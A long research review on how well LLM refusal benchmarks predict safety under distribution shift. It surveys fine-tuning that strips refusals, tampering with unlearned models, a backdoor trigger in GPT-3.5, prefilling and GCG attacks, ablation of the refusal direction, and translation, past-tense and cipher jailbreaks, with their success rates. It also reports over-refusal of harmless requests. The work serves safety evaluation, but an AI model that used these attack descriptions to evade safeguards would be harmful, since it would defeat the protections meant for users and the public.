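Removing a model's refusals gives access to abilities it already has. Training it to be better at something dangerous is a separate step, which usually takes more resources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested both steps on GPT-OSS-120B before OpenAI released it. A short stage of extra training brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without reducing general ability.

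The researchers then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing. The released model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on the same test, but it remained below expert level on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

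On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one test and scored worse on the rest. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing GPT-OSS might add a little to what people could already do with open models in biology. OpenAI was assessing its own product, which is a reason for caution. However, the researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training, so if anything the comparison overstates how much GPT-OSS added. The comparison covers only models available in mid-2025, so its conclusion doesn't carry over to stronger open models released since.

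Prompts alone can miss much of what a model knows. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge. The most successful method lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks all used 16 training steps or fewer.

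For 64 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. That number fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute added its own prompt attacks. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve, even for a model whose weights are secret. A refusal benchmark underestimates what such an attack might achieve, because it uses only the prompts that are easiest to refuse. Che and colleagues also tested nine models with different kinds of refusal training. Fine-tuning was again usually the stronger attack, but nine models were too few to show whether models that better resist prompt attacks also better resist tampering.

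### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusal is easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of ability on other subjects.

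The filtered models resisted fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training. They still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

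This resistance has been shown only against attacks with a limited budget. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more computing power. Their evidence on filtering is less encouraging, since GPT-OSS had about half as much biology-related training data as OpenAI's o4-mini but did about as well on biology tests. The two results are compatible, however, because halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it.

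Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt, because the filtered models could usually find the answer to a question in a passage that contained it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model would probably add little. Their tests were multiple-choice and fill-in questions about facts, which don't measure how much practical help a filtered model could give.

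A refusal benchmark would not measure this kind of protection. The filtered models had no refusal training, so they would probably score poorly even on questions they could not answer. A model that refuses every harmful request may still have all the dangerous knowledge. But filtering can't replace refusal everywhere, since a model needs no specialist knowledge to write a threatening message.

### Misuse and everyday use

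The evidence suggests that refusal scores are nearly irrelevant to determined misuse of open-weight models. Somebody who plans to remove refusal gains almost nothing from choosing a model that refuses 90% of requests over one that refuses 99%, because both will refuse at about the same rate afterward. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a model with its refusals removed, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

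The opposing view is that the score still describes the behaviour most people encounter. Wallace and colleagues criticise refusal tests for covering only the released version of a model, but they also call them a useful signal. Models without refusals made up less than 2% of those counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, although their share of actual use could be larger or smaller. Refusal may also stop a curious or impulsive person who would not bother to look for a copy without refusals. This benefit is plausible, but none of these studies measured how many such people there are.

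A refusal score is relevant to the released weights and to some ordinary fine-tuned versions of them. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, refusal usually survived training on a narrow task and usually weakened after training on general instructions. A company that adapts a model to medical exam questions therefore has some reason to expect the published score to hold, while one that trains it on a broad set of instructions has little reason to. Either company can rerun the benchmark on its own version, which is less trouble than discovering a problem through its users.

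Retesting is less reliable when the fine-tuned model comes from a stranger. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included the trigger. An organisation that downloaded such a model and reran a standard refusal benchmark would probably have found nothing wrong.

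## Why does safety training carry over to some changes and not others?

Ordinary safety training can unintentionally make a model's refusals depend on the form of a request, much as someone can do deliberately by training in a hidden trigger. Training in 44 languages protected models almost as well in 16 other languages. But one form of consistency training made OLMo-2-7B resistant to random typing errors and more vulnerable to attacks that add text. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these uneven results, and the explanations predict different failures.

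### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The other is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user might ask the model to open its reply enthusiastically. The instruction is harmless in itself, but text that opens enthusiastically seldom continues with a refusal. A model could therefore fail to refuse a plain English request that its safety training covered well.

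"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested competing objectives by giving GPT-4 the same 32 harmful requests with matched pairs of instructions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven requests (22%) when told to open enthusiastically and to two (6%) when told to open with a neutral greeting, a difference that could be chance. It gave harmful answers to 25% when the instructions ruled out the usual refusal phrases and to none when those rules were reversed to encourage apologies, a difference less likely to be chance. An attack that combined conflicting instructions with an encoded request and other techniques succeeded on 94%.

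The evidence is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so outsiders could not check which inputs it covered. It is also easier to explain failures by mismatched generalisation than to predict them. Predicting a failure requires estimating in advance how far an input is from the safety training, and the amount of text in a language was a poor guide to where Olmo 3.1 failed.

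### Learning the wrong cue

Safety training pairs whole requests with refusals, so a model can learn to refuse in response to any feature the harmful requests share. Claude v1.3 may have been an early case of this. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack Wei and colleagues tried failed. But the model also refused a harmless request in the same role play, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role play itself.

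In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless parts of harmful training requests, which they call refusal triggers. In "how to get into a cinema without paying", for example, the trigger is "how to get into a cinema". They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from a set of these requests. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B without refusals and trained it to refuse the originals.

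Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the stripped requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71.4%, and 45.4% in the loosest of three rewordings. The training had therefore extended refusal to requests that resembled its examples, whether or not those requests were harmful.

Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers. The refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2% on the hard prompts of OR-Bench, which are harmless but look risky, and from 95.8% to 1.0% on school maths problems. But the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

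This experiment probably exaggerates how strongly triggers work in ordinary products, because no company would release a model that refuses nearly every maths problem. Even the improved model refused far more of the OR-Bench prompts than the 16.8% it had refused before training. If models rely on cues, they should refuse harmless requests that contain them and answer harmful requests that lack them. The experiment supports only the first prediction. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests are the best evidence for the second, although the rewriting changed more than the cue words.

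### The first few words

Another explanation is about the answer instead of the request. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training reduces the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The model will give a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries, and will refuse almost perfectly on a benchmark. But if anything gets the model past its usual opening, the model will give a harmful answer nine times in ten. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

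"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports several signs that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with one of two stock phrases for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with an apology and a refusal. The probabilities that the base and safety-trained versions gave to the words of a harmful answer differed most over the first few tokens.

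Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer that could be penalised.

To test this, they trained Llama 2 on examples built from 256 harmful requests, in which the answer starts out harmful and switches to a refusal within the first 100 tokens. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can do.

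| Attack | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | Yes | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | Yes | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | No | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | No | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | No | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | No | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The protection carried over unevenly to two kinds of attack that the training did not include. The explanation predicts this, since GCG searches for text that makes the model open with agreement, and unusual sampling settings make the model more likely to stray from its usual opening. Newer training methods can also protect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the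 ratio was similar between positions 20 and 100 of the answer.

Shallow alignment may also explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusal. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens of its responses. When Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens, the rate after training on the same kind of data was 4.6%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit, but not on people who download a model and fine-tune it themselves.

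However, depth does not explain why changing the request would change how the answer begins. A request in Zulu doesn't supply the start of an answer, yet GPT-4 often failed to begin with a refusal. Explaining this requires looking at what happens inside the model before it writes anything.

### One direction or several

As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless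 requests, such as one asking Gemma 7B to list the health benefits of yoga.

If refusing many kinds of request depends on one internal signal, anything that weakens that signal weakens refusal in general. This would explain why refusal can fail under very different changes. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial text added to a request suppressed the signal.

More recently, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found related but distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of professional advice and of questions too vague to answer. Typical pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

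Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. A developer could therefore raise a refusal score this way without making the model any better at recognising harm.

Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate inside the model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal signal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. The harmfulness signal can even become clearer while the model is complying. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted a marker of the kind that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Harmful answers became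 easier to tell from harmless ones as they got longer.

### Harm recognised but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses this separation to study translation. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, we can't tell from its output whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and still didn't refuse.

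Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

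Next, they found a harmfulness direction using only the high-resource languages. Removing it almost eliminated refusal in Qwen and cut refusal rates to less than 15% in the other two models, so refusal depended on this direction. They then used the same direction to score requests in the low-resource languages. For most combinations of model and language, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some cases where the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests.

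The scores were lower, though. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2, so it refuses nearly all the harmful ones. In Yoruba, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones −1. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the model now refuses only about half of the harmful requests.

If this is roughly what happens, strengthening the signal should restore refusal. In Qwen it did, and low-resource languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones. But this is weak evidence by itself, because adding such a direction can make a model refuse anything. A better test is whether the boost restores refusal of harmful requests without much effect on harmless ones.

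Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier that uses the activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The system adds the direction for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones. When they set the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This closed about half of the gap with the high-resource languages. When they set the threshold using only high-resource languages, Qwen and Gemma still improved, but Llama got worse.

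The remaining failures had different causes. In Gemma, 94% of them were requests the classifier wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests the classifier labelled correctly but the model answered even with the added signal. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. A weak signal explains many of the failures, but some of the rest may come from poor recognition.

The experiment measured refusal, not harmful help. In Somali, most of Llama 3.1 8B's missing refusals were unusable text, so some of the apparent failures to act may be failures to write in the language. The harmful and harmless requests were also not matched pairs, so the direction could partly track topics common in harmful requests. Translation keeps the topic, so the results do not rule out reliance on cues.

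These results do support a narrower version of mismatched generalisation. The ability to represent a request as harmful carries over to new languages much better than the tendency to refuse it. Similarly, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal but left the harmfulness signal largely readable. Shallow alignment also fits these results, because if the signal is slightly too weak when the answer begins, the model misses the only point at which it can reliably refuse.

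### Training on intent

If models already represent harm under many changes of form, a modest amount of training might teach them to use that information more widely. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*. They put both harmful and harmless requests in the same seven framings, such as fiction, academic research and role play, so the framing did not indicate whether to refuse. The training answers first restated the bare request and then gave the model's own response to it.

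They used 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones, and developed two versions of the training. WIFA-Boost adds a second stage that prioritises safety. A-GCRT penalises the model if its tendency to refuse varies between framings of the same request. The table gives the average success rate of 15 kinds of attack outside the seven framings, and the refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

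| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, WIFA-Boost | Attacks, A-GCRT | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, WIFA-Boost | Over-refusal, A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 25.7% | 56.0% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 30.9% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

WIFA-Boost at least doubled over-refusal in every model, so some of its protection probably comes from refusing more often in general. A-GCRT's result for Qwen is more impressive because it lowered both attack success and over-refusal, but it did not lower both in the other two models.

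Several of the 15 attacks are role-play jailbreaks, which closely resemble two of the training framings. Past-tense requests are a better test of whether the training carries over to new attacks, since they resemble none of the framings. With WIFA-Boost, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 29.0% to 4.5% for Qwen, from 16.5% to 2.0% for Llama and from 32.0% to 17.0% for Mistral. The training therefore carried over to a form it did not contain, although much less so in Mistral.

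Safety training with WIFA-Boost did not carry over to ciphers. The success rate of cipher attacks rose from 10.0% to 17.5% for Qwen and from 1.5% to 9.0% for Llama. Practice at restating disguised requests may have made these models better at reading the cipher, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. Even familiar forms of attack could still succeed after training. One role-play attack worked on 74% of requests to Mistral after A-GCRT training.

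The measured improvement also depends on the judge. On five kinds of rewriting from SORRY-Bench, A-GCRT raised Qwen's average refusal rate from 22.1% to 46.7% when a larger Qwen model was the judge, and from 48.2% to 59.4% when GPT-4o was. Nearly all of this disagreement concerns the Caesar cipher. The Qwen judge counted 10.2% of the original model's cipher answers as refusals, and GPT-4o counted 97.7%. Many of those answers were probably nonsense, which GPT-4o counted as refusal and the Qwen judge did not. Without the cipher, the average gain is about 9 points with the Qwen judge and 13 with GPT-4o, so the improvement is real but smaller than the 24.6 points the Qwen judge gives with the cipher included.

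### Reasoning about policies and answers

OpenAI has tried to make safety training cover more kinds of requests by teaching models to reason about its safety policy before they answer. In this method, called deliberative alignment and used for o1 and o3, OpenAI first gives a model a request along with the written policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI then trains the model on that reasoning and the resulting answer, with the policy removed from the prompt. In principle, a model that has learned the policy could apply it to a form of request it has never seen.

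The pyrotechnics example is evidence that this did not fully work. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that o3 cited the policy when it refused the blunt request, but treated the neutral one as an engineering calculation. The model could reason about the rules, but whether it applied them still depended on how the request was worded.

Safe-completion training keeps the reasoning step but rewards helpfulness only in safe answers. This should reduce the conflict between objectives and make the wording of a request matter less.

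Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and by 10 on openly malicious ones. It was also more helpful on harmless requests, so the gain did not come from refusing more. But GPT-5 is also a better model in many other ways, which could explain some of the gain. When the researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on malicious ones.

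These results are good evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts came from users, but weaker evidence about distribution shift. The comparison sorted prompts by intent and topic, with no separate figures for encoded or translated requests. OpenAI also has not said how closely its training prompts resembled the test prompts, so some of the gain could come from training on similar conversations.

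### How far the fixes reach

An optimistic reading of these results is that refusal generalises better as models and training methods improve. Under many shifts, a request's harmfulness can still be detected inside the model, so training may only need to connect it to refusal more reliably. Deeper alignment helped against GCG attacks without training on them, and framing the same requests in seven ways helped against past-tense rewording. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, averaged no more than 0.5% harmful answers in dozens of languages.

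On the pessimistic reading, each fix covers the shifts it was trained on and a few similar ones. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but at least one of 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. Fine-tuning on refusals of past-tense requests fixed that weakness, but little else was tested. Wei and colleagues argued that scale would not solve the problem, because larger models gain new abilities that safety training then has to cover, such as reading a cipher. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

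Protection has repeatedly carried over to attacks absent from training, so the strict version of the pessimistic view is wrong. But the strongest results for the optimistic view come from companies that do not publish their safety data. If Qwen3.5 refuses in Yoruba, it may have generalised from other languages, or Alibaba, its developer, may have trained it on Yoruba refusals. Users benefit either way, but only generalisation would be a reason to expect the model to refuse in a language or format that Alibaba never considered.

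Partial generalisation also protects much less against a person who can keep trying. After WIFA-Boost, the 15 attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, and the most successful one succeeded 18.0% of the time. Someone who tried all 15 on each request would succeed on 18% of requests if the other attacks worked only where the most successful one did, and on about 78% if the attacks succeeded or failed independently.

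## Do models that score better stay ahead under shift?

Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which will fail less on reworded or translated requests. A refusal benchmark can rank the models correctly even if its scores are far from their failure rates on those requests, as long as the shift weakens refusal by about the same amount in every model. If the shift affects some models much more than others, perhaps because their safety training covered it less well, the ranking can change.

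### Comparing two orders

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. Rank n models on direct requests, rank them again under the shift, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four models fail on 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of direct requests, and on 20%, 35%, 50% and 90% of the same requests after rewording. Then ρ is 1 because the order is unchanged, even though every model fails far more often after rewording. If the middle two models swapped places after rewording, each would have a rank difference of d = 1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would fill, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists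 of ranks.

Counting pairs is easier to interpret. The count shows how often the model that did better on direct requests also did better under the shift, across all pairs of models with different direct scores. Guessing which model does better under the shift would be right about half the time.

### Rewording and translation

The table gives both measures for experiments on the past tense, rewriting that removes cue words, and translation. The correlations and counts are new calculations from the papers' published attack success rates.

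| Shift | Models | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, JailbreakBench | 8 | 0.86 | 19 of 21 |
| Rewriting, AdvBench | 10 | 0.20 | 24 of 43 |
| Rewriting, HarmBench | 10 | −0.11 | 21 of 44 |
| Rewriting, StrongREJECT | 10 | 0.42 | 28 of 43 |
| Translation, HarmBench | 8 | 0.33 | 15 of 24 |

The models' ranking largely held when requests were rephrased in the past tense. The four models that had refused every direct request all had lower attack success rates than the other four. But those four had tied on the benchmark, and their past-tense attack success rates ranged from 27% to 74%.

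The 0.86 also depends on very few answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each answered one direct request out of 100. If both had refused, six models would have tied at zero and the correlation would have been 0.55. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also scored the same answers with two other judges, and the correlation falls to 0.50 with Llama 3 70B and 0.67 with a keyword match. The correlation for the future tense, with GPT-4 as the judge, is 0.66. All of these are positive, so the direct scores probably contained some information about the order, but less than 0.86 suggests.

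Direct scores predicted performance much less well when Golchin and Wetter had the requests rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original AdvBench requests but had the highest failure rate of the ten models after rewriting. Leaving it out raises the correlation between direct and rewritten scores from 0.20 to 0.58. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the best direct score but were the two worst models after rewriting.

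Some of this disorder is noise, since six of the ten rewritten HarmBench scores lie between 78.5% and 81%, and each is based on 200 requests, which gives it a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Noise in the direct scores is a less likely explanation, because the ten models rank in almost the same order on the original AdvBench requests as on the original HarmBench ones (correlation 0.97). The direct scores therefore measured something stable about how these models treat blunt requests, at least with one judge, but it predicted little about how they treat the rewritten ones.

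In the translation experiment, the correlation between English and translated scores is 0.33 across all eight models, or 0.22 if the baseline is the English version of the templates instead of the original requests. Olmo 3.1 32B is the main reason the correlation is low. It tied for the best English score and had the worst score in translation, and without it the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.80. *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that English results do not predict safety in other languages. That is a little too strong for the order of the other seven models, but it is a fair warning, because nothing in the English scores marked Olmo as the exception, and someone choosing a model by those scores could easily have picked it.

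A large difference in direct scores does not reliably predict which model will do better under shift either. R2D2 was by far the worst of its group on direct requests and stayed worst when the requests were put in the past tense. Grok 4 was also by far the worst on the original AdvBench requests, but three models did worse after the requests were rewritten.

### How little eight models can show

Two unrelated rankings of eight models would have a correlation beyond ±0.74 about 5% of the time by chance. For ten models, the threshold is about ±0.65. Only the past-tense result exceeds its threshold. Rough 95% intervals, which treat the models as a random sample, run from 0.37 to 0.98 for the past tense, from −0.5 to 0.75 for rewritten AdvBench requests and from −0.5 to 0.85 for translation. All three intervals include 0.5, so the true correlation could be the same for each shift. These experiments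 can't show that rankings hold up better under some kinds of shift than others, although they may.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give an example of how results from a small group of models can mislead. They compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether the model itself will carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

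With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off, as models that were better at recognising harmless records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance alone would produce. The 18-model result is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

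The same study also has some of the better evidence that models that score better stay ahead under shift. Wang and colleagues gave 19 models 50 forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT in three jailbreak templates. The models that were safer on AgentHarm also tended to be safer on these prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for scores on two tests of general knowledge. AgentHarm's tasks are explicitly malicious, so this roughly compares direct requests with disguised ones.

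The result may be stronger partly because AgentHarm separates models much better than most refusal benchmarks do. The 18 models in the main comparison scored from 0.24 to 0.89, where 1 is safest. However, the score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so an incompetent model can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the 18 and one of the lowest scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The interval for the correlation is also wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled by developer instead of by model.

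### Direct and jailbreak scores for 20 models

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) provide a larger set of paired scores in *aiXamine*. They ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, and they publish results for every test for the 20 models with the best overall scores. Each model has a "safety alignment" score, the average of nine tests that mostly use undisguised prompts, and a "jailbreak robustness" score, the average over three kinds of attack on AdvBench requests.

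On one of the nine safety tests, all 20 models scored 100%. Their jailbreak scores ranged from 47% to 99%, so that test could not be used to predict which models would resist jailbreaks.

The full safety score looks like an even worse guide. Its rank correlation with the jailbreak score, calculated from the published tables, is −0.52, meaning that models that scored higher on safety with ordinary prompts tended to resist jailbreaks less. But this result comes from five Qwen3.5 models, which resisted nearly every jailbreak and scored between 29% and 48% on two of the safety tests. Those two tests, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective API, are built around automatic content filters for things like toxic language and have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

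The table shows what happens to the correlation as the comparison gets closer to direct requests against jailbreaks.

| Safety tests counted | All 20 models | Without Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.52 | 0.10 |
| Without the two filter-based tests | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Also without a test that includes adversarial prompts | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Dropping two of the nine tests changes the result from a reversed order to one that mostly holds. A reader who saw only the overall safety score could not know this. The positive results also depend heavily on Qwen3.5, whose five models share a developer and probably much of their safety training, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Among the other 15 models, scores on the direct tests barely predict the order under attack.

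Two of those 15 show that small differences can mislead. On the six remaining direct tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 99.3% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 97.8%. But under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, Phi-4 remained safe on only 10% of requests, compared with 96% for Claude. The direct scores had little room to separate the models, since all 20 averaged between 95.0% and 99.8% on the six tests.

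The way the 20 models were selected could also have weakened the relation. Models were selected for a high average score across nine areas, including safety and jailbreaks, so a model that did badly in both was likely to be left out. Deniz and colleagues also left the companies' content filters on, so some hosted models' scores may reflect the filter rather than the model.

Models' results under one attack seem to predict their results under another better than direct tests do. Among the 15 models other than Qwen3.5, the order under ciphers has a correlation of 0.59 with the order under PAIR and −0.22 with the order on the six direct tests. The 0.59 is only just beyond the threshold for chance, which is about ±0.52 with 15 models, and some models may have looked safe because they could not read the ciphers. Deniz and colleagues stress how poorly robustness carries over from one style of jailbreak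 to another. Within a single jailbreak test, a model's best and worst categories differed by 47 points on average. This is a strong argument against predicting models' scores but a weaker one against predicting their order, because a kind of attack that is harder for every model does not change their ranks.

### Do refusal benchmarks agree with each other?

If refusal were one stable property of a model, refusal benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though only 48 of the benchmarks were reliable enough to analyse. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

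Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated consistently with each other, as did scores on knowledge benchmarks, but many of the correlations between refusal benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The refusal benchmarks included HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, a set of jailbreaks, and translations into German, French and Spanish, so distribution shift may explain some of the weak correlation. The rest comes from differences in topic, scoring and the definition of refusal.

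The weak agreement seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.97 between the original AdvBench and HarmBench requests. Different set-ups probably explain the discrepancy. Golchin and Wetter used one judge and two sets of blunt requests, while Desai and colleagues scored each benchmark by its own method. The crossed comparison of five prompt sets and five scorers also suggested that changing the judge can rearrange a ranking even when the requests stay the same.

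To measure how much the scoring method matters, Desai and colleagues asked whether benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agree more when they share a concept or when they share a format. When they divided formats by whether a model acts as the judge, sharing a format strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.53), but sharing a concept did not (−0.06). With three categories of format, both predicted agreement, though format mattered more (0.28 against 0.14).

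This is good reason to suspect that judges shape the rankings, but the test can't fully separate the effect of sharing a judge from the effect of testing refusal with free-text answers. Almost the same benchmarks do both. All the benchmarks here with a model judge test refusal, and the only refusal benchmark without one is a multiple-choice test, which ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did. A cleaner experiment would score the same refusal answers with and without a model judge.

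Desai and colleagues also warn against reading weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. Refusal may have several aspects. A model can be strict about weapons but relaxed about legal advice, so two valid tests of different aspects could rank models differently. Their method detects disagreement but does not identify its cause. The weak agreement does not seem to be limited to older models, since it held separately for those released before and after October 2024.

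Someone choosing a model may care less about the cause than the result. If two refusal benchmarks rank two models differently on their own prompts, there is little reason to trust either ranking on prompts that neither benchmark contains.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Desai and colleagues found a strong correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones: models that did more of the first also tended to do more of the second. Deniz and colleagues found a weaker version of this trade-off, with a correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. A model may therefore rank well, and stay ahead under a shift, only because it is more reluctant to answer in general.

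Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as distinct concepts, partly on the basis of individual answers. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, first from one underlying trait per model and then from a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits improved the predictions by 0.021 for a typical pair of refusal benchmarks, and by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal one. (The scale is the chance of rating a random success above a random failure.)

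The second figure may overstate how separate the two are. The one-trait method assumes that more of the trait helps on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent a trait that helps on one and hurts on the other, as a general reluctance to answer would. The results are therefore also compatible with a single trait of this kind.

### Ability and averages

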